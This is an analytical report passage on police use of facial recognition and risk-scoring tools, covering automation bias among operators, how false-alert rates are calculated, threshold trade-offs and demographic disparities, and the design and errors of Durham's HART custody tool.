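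To limit such influences, one police fingerprint service hides names from examiners and has them finish analysing the crime-scene mark before they see any candidate, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. It is also considering whether to remove the scores and shuffle the list. If Dror and Wertheim are right, shuffling would help more than removing the scores. In a face search, however, an operator given 50 shuffled faces could no longer start with the most likely match.

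The man wrongly arrested in South Wales was far down the list, so the ranking cannot explain his arrest. If anything, the operator should have paid more attention to the ranking. The mistake may have been assuming that someone on the list had to be the stalker.

### Faces with a verdict attached

Other researchers have given people a verdict instead of a list. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment, by Fysh and Bindemann, in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. An on-screen label gave the answer of a fictitious algorithm. The label was right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the rest. People did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore it. This suggests that warning police officers about over-reliance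 may not prevent it.

People respond to a decision in the same way whether they believe it came from a computer or a person. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers saw an earlier decision about each pair that they believed a computer had made, others saw one they believed a person had made, and a comparison group saw none. Both kinds of decision shifted the ratings by about the same amount.

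The investigator receives a face-recognition result that an operator has already approved. Even if she distrusts the software, she may accept the operator's opinion without realising how much it influences what she sees in the photographs. Training that only makes her more sceptical of computers would not address this.

The influence is often useful, because modern face-recognition software is usually better than the average person at this task. When researchers based the labels on a real system's output, people who saw them were more accurate than people who judged alone. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that software also helped people with rare mismatches, such as the occasional traveller with someone else's passport, though it could bias them. In police searches, by contrast, most candidates are mismatches and true matches are rare.

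A person working with the software can do better than either alone only if she corrects its mistakes and defers to it when she is wrong. The few experiments on the subject, reviewed in the same paper, suggest that people fall well short of this and follow the software's verdicts whether or not they are correct.

They also rely on the software more when the comparison is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decision influenced people more when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people comparing faces also relied more on automation when they were short of time, though time pressure has had mixed effects in other kinds of work. An officer on the street may have only a few seconds to compare a partly covered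 face.

### A simulated police face search

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 American adults a task closer to police work. Each participant saw a surveillance picture of a robber and three faces that face-recognition software had supposedly suggested. The researchers had actually searched online for people who resembled the robber and were presumably innocent, so the right answer was "none of them".

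In one task, each of the three faces came with an invented confidence score. Participants rated the face scored 98 as the most similar, at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 for the face scored 90 and 3.20 for the face scored 84. But when they had to say which man was the robber, they chose the three about equally often.

Even the change in impression may not be due to the scores. The researchers showed the faces in random order but always gave the first a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so participants who favoured the first face would have produced the same result. Dror and Wertheim, who varied order and score separately, found that only the order affected their examiners' errors.

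More worryingly, 110 of the 149 participants picked somebody, and only 37 said that none of the three was the robber. An operator with the same tendency would accuse many innocent people if, as in Scotland, most searches produced no lead. The experiment does not show how much of this tendency comes from the software, since no group compared the same faces without being told that software had suggested them.

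In the other task, biographies replaced the scores. One man supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, another was in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Participants most often identified the man with convictions as the robber, although the biographies were randomly assigned to the faces. The biographies had a smaller effect on how similar the faces looked, which fell just short of statistical significance.

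Perhaps participants reasoned that a man with convictions for robbery was more likely to have committed another robbery. They had reason to consider this, because they were asked who had committed the crime as well as whose face matched. An investigator has to consider both questions, and should rule out a man who was in prison on the day of the crime. But an operator who does the same may pass on an opinion about a man's guilt as if it were an opinion about his face. The South Wales and Gwent policy makes this possible by letting operators use local intelligence.

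Stewart and Kukucka recruited members of the public, who may not have taken the task very seriously. When participants were tested on six statements about what they had seen, only 21 made fewer than two mistakes. Some may never have noticed the scores, so the experiment is poor evidence that scores have no effect on trained operators. But training does not remove the influence of background information. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

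### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between studies comes from differences in what they compared. Suppose people get 15 per cent of cases wrong when they work alone and 40 per cent wrong when they receive bad advice, whether from a computer or an expert. A study that compares bad advice with no advice will find a large effect, while one that compares the computer's advice with the expert's will find no difference and report no automation bias.

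Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with an expert, while Fysh and Bindemann compared correct labels with incorrect ones. Because they tested different things, their findings can both be true even though they appear to conflict. Howard and colleagues made both comparisons in one experiment and found that the verdicts influenced people regardless of their source. For a police force, the effect of wrong advice is the more important result, because wrong advice can lead to a wrongful arrest whether it comes from an algorithm or a colleague.

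People's response also depends on whether they have an opinion before the advice arrives. The Dutch officers already knew how robbers escape. Hardly anyone starts with an opinion about whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same man, and if the software's answer is already on the screen, they see it before they can form their own.

This may explain why Dutch officers resisted advice on a prediction, even though earlier studies of prediction tasks mostly found automation bias. Many participants in those studies knew nothing about the people whose behaviour they were predicting. A sergeant who has dealt with a suspect for years has much more knowledge to weigh against the score, so she is less likely to defer to it, whether or not her own judgement is right.

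Officers may also have an opinion about a tool's advice without being able to check it. A face-search operator with two clear photographs can look again and find a scar that rules the man out. A custody officer can't check a risk score this way, and if the suspect moves away, the officer may never find out whether the score was right. He could override scores for years, remember the times he was right and never learn that the tool would have done better. Selective adherence can therefore last longer with risk scores than with face searches, where a mistake sometimes comes to light within hours.

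Finally, the researchers measured different things. Selten and colleagues mainly measured trust, Snow recorded what people said about themselves, and Howard and colleagues collected similarity ratings, none of which is the same as a decision. Stewart and Kukucka's participants changed their ratings but not their choices, and the practitioner who told Snow that flags would not guide her then let them guide her. Dror and Wertheim's evidence is stronger in this respect because they recorded examiners' decisions in what the examiners believed was real work.

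### What to expect from each police tool

Officers are probably most likely to defer to live facial recognition. An alert identifies someone the officer doesn't know, and the officer has little time to check it. Where false alerts are as rare as in London, most officers would also get no practice in rejecting one.

The operator of a retrospective search has more time and can expect most candidates to be wrong. The most likely errors are choosing someone from a list that does not contain the right person and giving too much weight to the faces at the top. Background information may make both errors more likely. This is an inference from studies of fingerprint examiners and members of the public, and experienced face-search operators may do better.

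An investigator can trust a result too much or too little. If she has no suspect, the operator's verdict may persuade her to see a likeness. If she already suspects someone, she may welcome a match to him and look for faults in a match to anyone else. Her force could mistake this fault-finding for healthy scepticism, even though she would have accepted an equally poor match to her own suspect without question.

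An officer who receives a number-plate alert can look at the plate and see whether the camera confused an 8 with a B. She can't see as easily whether the list entry that triggered the alert is out of date, so she is more likely to defer to that part of the alert.

How officers respond to a risk score depends largely on how well they know the person. Experienced officers who know the suspect or victim are likely to follow the score selectively, or to ignore it if they do not understand how it works. New officers who have only the file more closely resemble the online workers and are more likely to defer to the score. Both groups may act on a high score for a victim more readily than they relax because of a low one.

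Supervisors who receive crime-location forecasts usually have firm views about their area, so selective adherence is likely unless the force requires them to follow the map. If a forecast points to an estate they already consider troublesome, they may send a patrol without asking whether the forecast relies on crimes that were recorded because of past patrols there.

None of these studies tested generative text assistants, but the same considerations apply. An officer who interviewed a witness can check the draft statement against her memory and notes, but she will probably accept a summary of a file she has not read.

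## A tool's limits: error rates, thresholds and conditions of use

An officer needs to know how often a tool is wrong to judge how far to rely on it. Police forces publish error rates for live facial recognition, but she can infer almost nothing about the person in front of her from the usual ones.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

Police in Western Australia trialled live facial recognition from June to October 2026. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, of which 9 were incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065 per cent, which is the number of incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. As a share of the alerts, the error rate was 3.1 per cent.

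The first rate is useful to a passer-by who wants to know how likely the system is to flag him by mistake. An officer making a stop needs the 3.1 per cent figure, because she only deals with people who have set off an alert, and about one alert in 32 was for the wrong person.

London's Metropolitan Police also counts errors per face scanned. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) claims a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, based on 10 false alerts among more than three million faces. The announcement omits the total number of alerts, which POST gives as 2,077. About 0.5 per cent of the alerts were therefore wrong.

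The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at railway stations and had the same rate of false alerts per face as London. But *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports that the system had raised only one alert by June, and that it was false.

| | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong per face | Wrong per alert |
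|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| London, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Railway stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by the end of September the rail police had scanned more than 500,000 faces using live facial recognition, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. One alert is far too few to judge the system by, but an error rate per face scanned can look excellent even when a system has found nobody.

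An alert in Western Australia was about six times as likely to be wrong as one in London, although the software made only about twice as many mistakes per face. The rest of the gap arose because London's system raised an alert for roughly every 1,400 faces and Western Australia's for every 4,700, so London had many more correct alerts for each mistake. The numbers of mistakes, nine and ten, were also small, and an identical trial could easily have produced five or fourteen.

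The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) shows how confusing rates per face can become. In Croydon on 9 January, one of nine alerts was false, but the Met lists the false alert rate as 0.01 per cent because it divides that one alert by the roughly 7,720 people who walked past. In Uxbridge on 1 October, there was one false alert among about 12,300 faces, and the Met lists the rate as 0.00008 per cent when it should be 0.008 per cent. Someone apparently worked out the fraction and added a percentage sign without multiplying by 100, a mistake that is easy to miss when every rate is close to zero.

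The list has 17 false alerts among about 2,880 up to 16 October, or 0.6 per cent. It also has about 50 "true alerts unconfirmed", presumably cases where the operator thought the match was right but nobody established who the person was. Most were probably right, since officers rarely find an alert to be false. If all were wrong, the rate of false alerts would be about 2.3 per cent.

Neither kind of rate includes the wanted people who walked past unrecognised. The Met lists a false alert rate of 0 per cent for Leytonstone on 5 August, when the system raised no alerts, but software that never recognised anyone would have the same rate.

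Arrest totals also need careful interpretation. Suffolk's police reported four arrests across three operations in August 2026, but two of the arrests happened during a deployment that raised no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

### How many of the people sought are in the database

In a retrospective search, the base rate is the proportion of searches in which the person sought is in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches with a tool that returns the right person in 90 per cent of searches where that person is in the database, and a wrong person in 5 per cent of searches where the person sought is not.

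If half the people sought are in the database, the searches produce 450 correct leads and 25 wrong ones, so about 5 per cent of the leads are wrong. If only a tenth are in the database, the tool performs just as well but produces 90 correct leads and 45 wrong ones, so 33 per cent are wrong.

If *p* is the proportion of people who are in the database, then

share of leads that are wrong = 0.05 × (1 − *p*) / [0.9 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)]

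This calculation assumes that each search produces one lead or none, and that a search for someone in the database never returns anyone else. In reality it sometimes will, which raises the share of wrong leads. The calculation also applies the same two error rates to every search, although a blurred picture is harder to match than a sharp one.

An investigator can't know *p* exactly, but she can often tell whether it is high or low. A man who steals from the same shops every week has probably been in custody before, while a tourist who punches someone in a pub has probably never been in custody in Britain.

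The order of searches also affects how much to trust a match. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that Metropolitan Police staff told the data protection regulator they search the Police National Database only if the force's own system returns no match. The first search has already picked out many of the people who were easy to find. The rest are probably less likely to be in any police database, so a match from the second search deserves more doubt.

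When few searches produce a lead, even a low error rate can make a large share of the leads wrong. The imaginary tool above would have produced at least 190 leads from Police Scotland's 3,813 searches even if none of the people sought had been in the database. The real process produced 57, so it must wrongly name people much less often than the imaginary tool. But if operators had passed on the wrong person in one search in 200, 19 of the 57 leads would have been wrong.

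Police in England and Wales may be unable to calculate what share of their facial recognition leads are wrong. The same Biometric Update article reports that HMICFRS found forces were not collecting the data needed to judge how well the technology works as an investigative tool. An officer who speaks to the person after a live recognition alert usually learns within minutes whether the alert was right, but an investigator following up a retrospective search may drop the lead for some other reason and never find out.

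Base rates matter even more for risk scores, because serious violence is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 victims will be seriously attacked again, and a tool flags nine of them along with 5 per cent of the other 990. It flags about 59 people, of whom about 50 would not have been seriously attacked again. Visiting all 59 may still be sensible, but it would be a mistake to assume that each of them will probably be attacked soon.

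### What a higher threshold costs and gains

The most detailed public figures on thresholds come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory tested the Cognitec software used for face searches on the Police National Database. Testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from acting and extras agencies and the rest police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

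With no threshold, the right face came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but the software also returns a list of wrong faces whenever the right one is not in the database. The table below shows the results as the testers raised the threshold. The false positive rate is the percentage of searches for people not in the database that returned a face above the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
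|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 is worthwhile. For every 1,000 searches of each kind, the police lose 8 correct matches but avoid 299 false positives, which are searches that return only wrong faces. Raising it again to 0.90 loses another 71 correct matches and avoids only 27 more false positives.

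Whether that second step is worthwhile depends on the case. Rob Watts, president of Corsight AI, whose software Essex Police used, makes this point in Biometric Update's *Essex police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight Digital Barriers*. He says a shopping centre with 40 million visitors a year wants an alert only when the system is very sure, while police hunting an armed murderer would look at much weaker matches. Police can do this as long as they have enough people to check the matches and treat them as weak.

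The Home Office's *Summary* of the test says that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99 per cent of searches for people in its database. Judging by the table, that setting must be about 0.80 or lower. The summary doesn't give the false positive rate for that setting, which the laboratory put at 2.7 per cent at 0.80 and nearly a third at 0.70. An operator needs to know this rate as well as the 99 per cent figure.

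In November 2024 police raised the national database's threshold and then lowered it again. According to the laboratory's figures, the incorrect matches that a lower threshold brings back are concentrated among searches for Asian and Black people. The benefit of a higher threshold is easy to undervalue because a force can easily see the leads it loses, but not the people it would otherwise have wrongly suspected.

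### The same score for different people

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8 per cent for women and 1.5 per cent for men. The difference was much greater among Black people, at 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men. For Asian people, the rate was 3.0 per cent for women and 5.3 per cent for men, a difference too small for the testers to rule out chance. The rate for Black women is uncertain because the test included only 60 of them, but it is clearly higher than the rate for Black men.

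These differences change how an operator should read a match. Suppose a tenth of the people sought are in the database and she sees a face that scores above 0.80. On the laboratory's figures, the chance that the person sought is not in the database is about 47 per cent if the picture she submitted shows a Black woman, and about 1 per cent if it shows a white woman.

The harm usually falls on an innocent person whom the software lists after comparing a stranger's picture with the database. That person usually belongs to the same group as the stranger. The laboratory estimated which groups these innocent people would come from if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests and set the threshold at 0.70. White men made up 69 per cent of the arrests it used but would be 29 per cent of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list. Asian men made up 7 per cent of the arrests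 but would be 27 per cent of those people.

According to Biometric Update, Thames Valley Police told Alvi Choudhury in writing that his arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology.

A high threshold removes these false positives but creates a different inequality. At 0.90, the software found 97.9 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3 per cent of the white ones and 86.9 per cent of the Black ones. Police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, so the lower rate can harm Black people even if it benefits some Black suspects.

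Live systems in London and South Wales use different software, made by NEC, with a threshold of 0.64. The laboratory's earlier test of that software found more false positives and some differences between groups at 0.58 and 0.56. It found no statistically significant bias at 0.6 and above, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025). Scores from different software are not comparable, so the 0.64 cannot be judged against the higher thresholds in the table, and an operator who changes systems has to learn the new scale.

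"No statistically significant bias" also means less than it seems to. BBC News' *"No arrests from false facial recognition alerts"* reports that eight of the Met's 10 false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, and that the force said the imbalance was not significant because the sample was so small. Whether it was significant also depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten about one time in 18; if a quarter were, about one time in 2,400.

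### Pictures and places outside the test

The laboratory used good pictures. If a volunteer's eyes were closed or the picture was blurred, the testers usually took another one. Each picture had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most of the volunteers faced the camera.

Police run retrospective searches on whatever images they can get, typically stills from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells or social media. None of the volunteers' pictures in the test came from CCTV. The testers warn that image quality can change the scores of both matching and non-matching faces, so police may need different thresholds for different pictures. If an operator submits a blurred still, the right man may score below the usual threshold. She can lower the threshold to find him, but then the search will return more of the wrong people, and she cannot tell from the published error rates how many.

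*London and Live Facial Recognition* (Reuters, 2026) reports that London's live watchlist consists mainly of custody photographs because CCTV images are not accurate enough. Retrospective searches, however, routinely use CCTV images. The operator's extra time partly justifies this, but using these images makes her review much more important than the near-perfect laboratory results suggest.

A live facial recognition system can perform badly when police give it unsuitable pictures. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police's system produced 173 correct alerts and 2,297 false ones, according to ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate at 2017 Champions League*. Biometric Update has a higher count of false alerts, 2,554. On either count, more than nine in ten alerts were wrong. The police blamed poor images from UEFA, Interpol and other agencies, along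 with an old version of the software and their own inexperience. By 2022 they had no false alerts, so the Cardiff figures are a poor guide to the present system.

The software can make mistakes even with a good picture. The laboratory's testers intervened in 28 searches that gave odd results. In some, the software couldn't find the eyes, and in others it had matched a small face in the background instead of the volunteer's. Testers could mark the position of the eyes by hand and run the search again. A police operator using a still from a busy shop needs to check for the same errors, because otherwise she might get a strong match to a bystander.

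Marking the eyes in a photograph doesn't alter the face, but other edits do. If an operator fills in a chin hidden behind a scarf, or pastes in open eyes from another photograph, the software converts the added parts into numbers along with the real ones. A high score may then show only that someone in the database has a chin like the one the operator added. A composite drawn from a witness's description has the same weakness because every feature depends on memory. The laboratory tested only unaltered photographs, so its error rates do not apply to altered photographs or composites.

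We can also learn little from these results about how the tool handles old photographs. The volunteers' pictures all came from one round of data collection in 2022, whereas a custody photograph might be ten years old. Someone photographed by police at 16 may look quite different at 26. If his old photograph scores too low, the operator might settle on a stranger whose photograph looks more like him now than his own does.

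The number of false positives also depends on the size of the database, because each extra photograph is another chance of finding a lookalike. The test used about 180,000 photographs, and the national database has about 19 million, over 100 times as many. If false positives rose in proportion, the rate of 0.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 20 per cent. The real increase could be quite different, because lookalikes are not spread evenly and the test database had equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. Black women are presumably a much smaller share of the national database, but even if they were only 1 per cent of it, it would have 190,000 photographs of them, six times as many as the test did.

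An error rate also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Police in New South Wales used a Cognitec product from 2011 without buying its updates, and switched it off after the press reported differences in accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec’s facial recognition*. In US government tests, Cognitec's software misidentified West Africans almost seven times as often as Europeans. The highest rate for any group was 0.538 per cent, for West African women aged 65 and over. That is the rate for comparing one photograph with another. If it applied to every comparison in a search of 180,000 photographs, the search would return nearly 1,000 wrong faces.

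Finally, the people in a test may differ from the people the police scan. The Western Australia Police Force partly bases its claim of accuracy on British tests by the National Physical Laboratory. The volunteers in the laboratory's police dataset presumably lived in Britain, and the testers compared results for Asian, Black and white people. This comparison can't show how well software recognises Aboriginal Australians. The force does say that the results come from "controlled environments", whereas conditions on a street in Perth are uncontrolled.

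### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought Idemia software to replace Cognitec's in national face searches. The Home Office's *Summary* of the laboratory's test on the software says that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant variation between demographic groups. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government plans to make the software available to police in 2027, and that the Home Office describes it as free of bias in independent testing.

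At a threshold of 0.85, the testers also found no statistically significant differences between groups in the old software's false positives, although the rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white people. So having a setting with no significant variation does not distinguish the new software from the old. The old software found 97.4 per cent of the right people at 0.85, and the new software would have to beat that at a setting with no significant variation to be a real improvement for police.

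It may well do so, since the Home Office chose it partly for its performance against competitors. But the summary does not include any error rates or the setting used. According to the summary, police may change the settings later, after monitoring the software in use. Operators will need to know when that happens, because a new threshold changes what a match means even if their screens look the same.

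### What a high score leaves open

To use a similarity score to estimate the chance that two pictures show the same person, an operator needs to know how likely it was that the database included the man she is looking for, how many other people were in it, and how often people like him produce false matches in pictures of that quality. Two men who each score 0.85 can therefore have very different chances of being the person in the picture.

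Close relatives are the clearest example, because their faces can be so alike that no threshold can be guaranteed to separate them while still recognising people reliably. The laboratory's volunteers included identical twins, whose photographs scored as highly against each other as two photographs of one person usually do. The testers left the twins out of their false positive rates. In London, officers stopped Shaun Thompson after the live system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

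A man whom a facial recognition tool identifies correctly may still be innocent. A still from a shop might show the thief or the customer who stood next to him, so a correct match with a score of 0.99 may be a match to a witness. The investigator needs evidence of what the man did, which another comparison of the photographs will not provide.

Critics of the technology sometimes confuse the two questions as well. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports that Bill Rowlings, who heads Civil Liberties Australia, argued that Western Australia's true error rate would be known only once the 122 people arrested had been to court. If half of them were not convicted, he said, the rate would be 50 per cent. He is right that an arrest does not prove guilt, but his measure would count it as an error if a court acquitted a man whom the cameras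 had correctly recognised. It would also count a false alert as a success if officers stopped the wrong man, found a knife on him and he was convicted.

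## A tool's logic: what it predicts, from what, and whether explanations help

An officer told to understand a tool's logic could learn what outcome the tool predicts, what data it uses, how that data affects the score, or what relevant information it lacks. People who ask for an explanation of a score usually want to know how the data affected it, which is the hardest of these to provide. Knowing what the tool predicts is much easier and often matters more.

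### The outcome behind the score

Police want to know who will commit crimes, but they only have records of the crimes that people reported or officers discovered, and of the people they arrested. A model trained on arrests predicts arrests, so Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that a tool's accuracy measures only how well it predicts recorded outcomes.

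Suppose 100 people on each of two estates sell cannabis. Police patrol one estate heavily and arrest 30 of its dealers, but they arrest only 10 on the other. A model trained on these arrests will rate dealers on the first estate as three times as risky, although they behave no differently. If the police then send more patrols there, they will make more arrests, and the next version of the model will show an even bigger difference. Testing the model against later arrests would not expose the problem, because the same patrols produced those arrests.

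The problem is smaller for crimes that police learn about wherever they happen. Victims and hospitals report many stabbings, while officers find most drugs by searching people. Kent and colleagues say good tools can reduce the distortion, particularly tools that predict violence.

The outcome a tool predicts can also depend on how hard the police tried. Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, describe a tool that predicts whether police will solve a case with the existing evidence, which helps them decide which cases to investigate. If detectives had rarely investigated bicycle thefts, they would have solved few of them, and a model trained on those results could rate new thefts as very unlikely to be solved. A supervisor would need to know that a low score might reflect how little effort police put into similar cases in the past.

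Some tools were not designed to make predictions. British officers, for example, use a checklist called DASH to structure conversations with domestic abuse victims about known risk factors. Kent and colleagues point out that its risk gradings still determine which victims get specialist help. In a study they cite, officers' predictions based on DASH did little better than chance.

### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

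Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) shows how much a custody officer can usefully learn about a model without following its calculations. The force developed it with Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that suspects whom HART rated as moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a programme meant to reduce reoffending without taking people to court.

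*Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) describes and tests the model. Urwin worked for Durham Constabulary and Barnes supervised her thesis, so the evaluation was not independent.

HART was a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the suspect is under 25 and whether he has been in custody in the past year, that ends in a prediction. Barnes built 509 trees from about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, using a different random selection of events and predictors for each tree. Each tree predicted one of three risk groups for the suspect, and HART assigned him to the group that the most trees predicted.

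A high-risk forecast meant the suspect would commit a serious offence within two years, such as murder, wounding, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence. Moderate risk meant only less serious offences, and low risk meant none.

An arrest could count as an offence in HART's data. Urwin examined three people whom HART would have rated low risk but who were then counted as having committed a serious offence. Police arrested one for rape and another for sexual activity with a child, but took no further action against either. The third was charged with arson and grievous bodily harm but acquitted. All three may have been guilty, since many offenders escape conviction, but they were counted in the data as proven mistakes by the model.

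HART used only Durham's own records, so it also missed arrests elsewhere. For comparison, the force asked custody officers to predict whether the suspect would be arrested "in the Durham force area". A violent man about to move to Newcastle would be less likely to be arrested in Durham but no less dangerous.

Most of the 34 predictors described the suspect's criminal history, such as how many offences he had committed and how old he was at the first. Others included his age, sex and postcode, and the number of intelligence reports about him. HART counted these reports regardless of their reliability. People in the high-risk group averaged 71 reports, compared with fewer than two in the low-risk group. If officers filed more reports about a man because they already thought he was dangerous, they could raise his risk rating, even if the reports were only gossip.

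Predictors did not always affect the rating in the way an officer might expect. People in the moderate-risk group had more past drug offences on average than those in the high-risk group. Of the people rated low risk, 41 per cent were in custody for violence, compared with 34 per cent of those rated high risk. Urwin suggests that many of these low-risk suspects had committed minor assaults. An officer would often be wrong to think a low rating must be a mistake because the suspect had just hit someone.

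### The errors Durham preferred

Urwin ran HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013, which Barnes had not used to build the tool, and compared its forecasts with police records for the next two years. The table shows the results per 1,000 custody events.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence recorded | Only lesser offences recorded | No offence recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
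| Moderate risk | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low risk | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |

About two-thirds of the high-risk forecasts were wrong. They were still informative, because suspects rated high-risk were nearly three times as likely as the average suspect to have a serious offence recorded against them.

HART was designed to overestimate risk more often than underestimate it, because Durham thought it worse to rate a dangerous person as low risk than a harmless person as high risk. In the 2013 test, it overestimated risk 2.26 times as often as it underestimated it. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Barnes said that the power of machine learning comes from deciding which errors are most important to avoid.

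Urwin concludes that if officers follow the forecast, Durham can be 98 per cent sure of avoiding the worst error, a serious offence by someone rated low risk. The 98 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 88 per cent of all the suspects had no serious offence recorded. HART also rated 49 of the 119 suspects who did have one as moderate risk, which would have made them eligible for Checkpoint.

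Of the 185 suspects the tool rated high risk in the table, 100 had only lesser offences recorded, so they belonged in the moderate-risk group. If the tool had been in use, this exaggeration could have denied them the chance to avoid prosecution. A custody officer who did not know about the built-in caution might have made this worse by treating borderline suspects as high risk "to be safe", when the model had already done so.

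### The dispute over postcodes

HART's predictors included the suspect's postcode area and a code for his type of neighbourhood. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reports that Durham police bought neighbourhood profiles from Experian, the credit-reference company. One profile was called "Asian Heritage". Another, "Crowded Kaleidoscope", described multicultural families in overcrowded flats and listed Abdi and Asha as typical names. Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on predictive policing tools, calls the profiles racist.

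Durham also knew that using postcodes could create a feedback loop like the one on the two estates, in which forecasts send police to an area and the resulting arrests confirm the forecasts. Fair Trials quotes a 2017 study of HART that warned of this.

Urwin argues in defence that a force can leave out any predictor, but may then make worse forecasts and fail to protect victims. She also suggests that the racial bias found in American tools may not apply in Durham, where 97 per cent of the people arrested are white. But such bias could still affect the other 3 per cent, and a white suspect can also object if living in a poor area raises his risk rating.

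Removing the postcodes might not have solved the problem. Kent and colleagues explain that a complex model can often infer a missing characteristic from the remaining data. A man from a heavily policed estate is likely to have more arrests and intelligence reports, and HART would still have used both. Postcodes are easier to object to, but criminal history may carry much of the same bias and is also one of the best predictors of reoffending.

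### How a custody officer could sensibly disagree

In autumn 2016, Durham's custody officers made their own forecasts for 888 custody events without seeing HART's. Their forecasts matched HART's 56 per cent of the time. That is only modestly better than chance, because the officers and HART both forecast moderate risk so often that unrelated forecasts would have matched about 45 per cent of the time. The officers gave a high-risk rating to only about one in ten of the suspects HART rated high risk.

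Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports Barnes's preliminary finding that HART was only slightly more accurate than the officers. HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers 52.2 per cent. HART's advantage was clearer in low-risk forecasts, where it was right 78.8 per cent of the time and the officers 66.5 per cent.

Fair Trials compares HART's overall accuracy of 53.8 per cent to flipping a coin, but with three risk groups, a random guess would be right only a third of the time. HART's accuracy was still unimpressive, because rating everyone as moderate risk would have been right 48 per cent of the time in the 2013 data. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a tool designed to make more of one kind of error to avoid another.

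An officer who wanted to depart from HART's forecast needed to know what information the model had already used. Suppose it rated a man as moderate risk, but the officer thought he was high risk because of his long record in Durham. The model had already used that record, so she would be counting it twice. A robbery conviction from Leeds on the Police National Computer would be a much better reason, because the model had not used it. Urwin found that the national computer held more criminal history for two of the nine people she studied, and warning markers for five, such as for violence or mental health.

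Some relevant facts are not in any police database. Kent and colleagues give the example of a gang targeting a suspect. They recommend that officers depart from a score only because of circumstances the tool does not capture, and that they record their reasons. Overrides can easily do harm. Kent and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners' changes made a risk tool's predictions less accurate, especially when the changes lowered the scores.

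An officer can also accept the forecast and still make a different decision, because HART estimated only how often people with similar records were arrested again. It did not estimate whether Checkpoint would help this particular man, or whether prosecution would make him lose the job that was keeping him out of trouble.

### How HART ended

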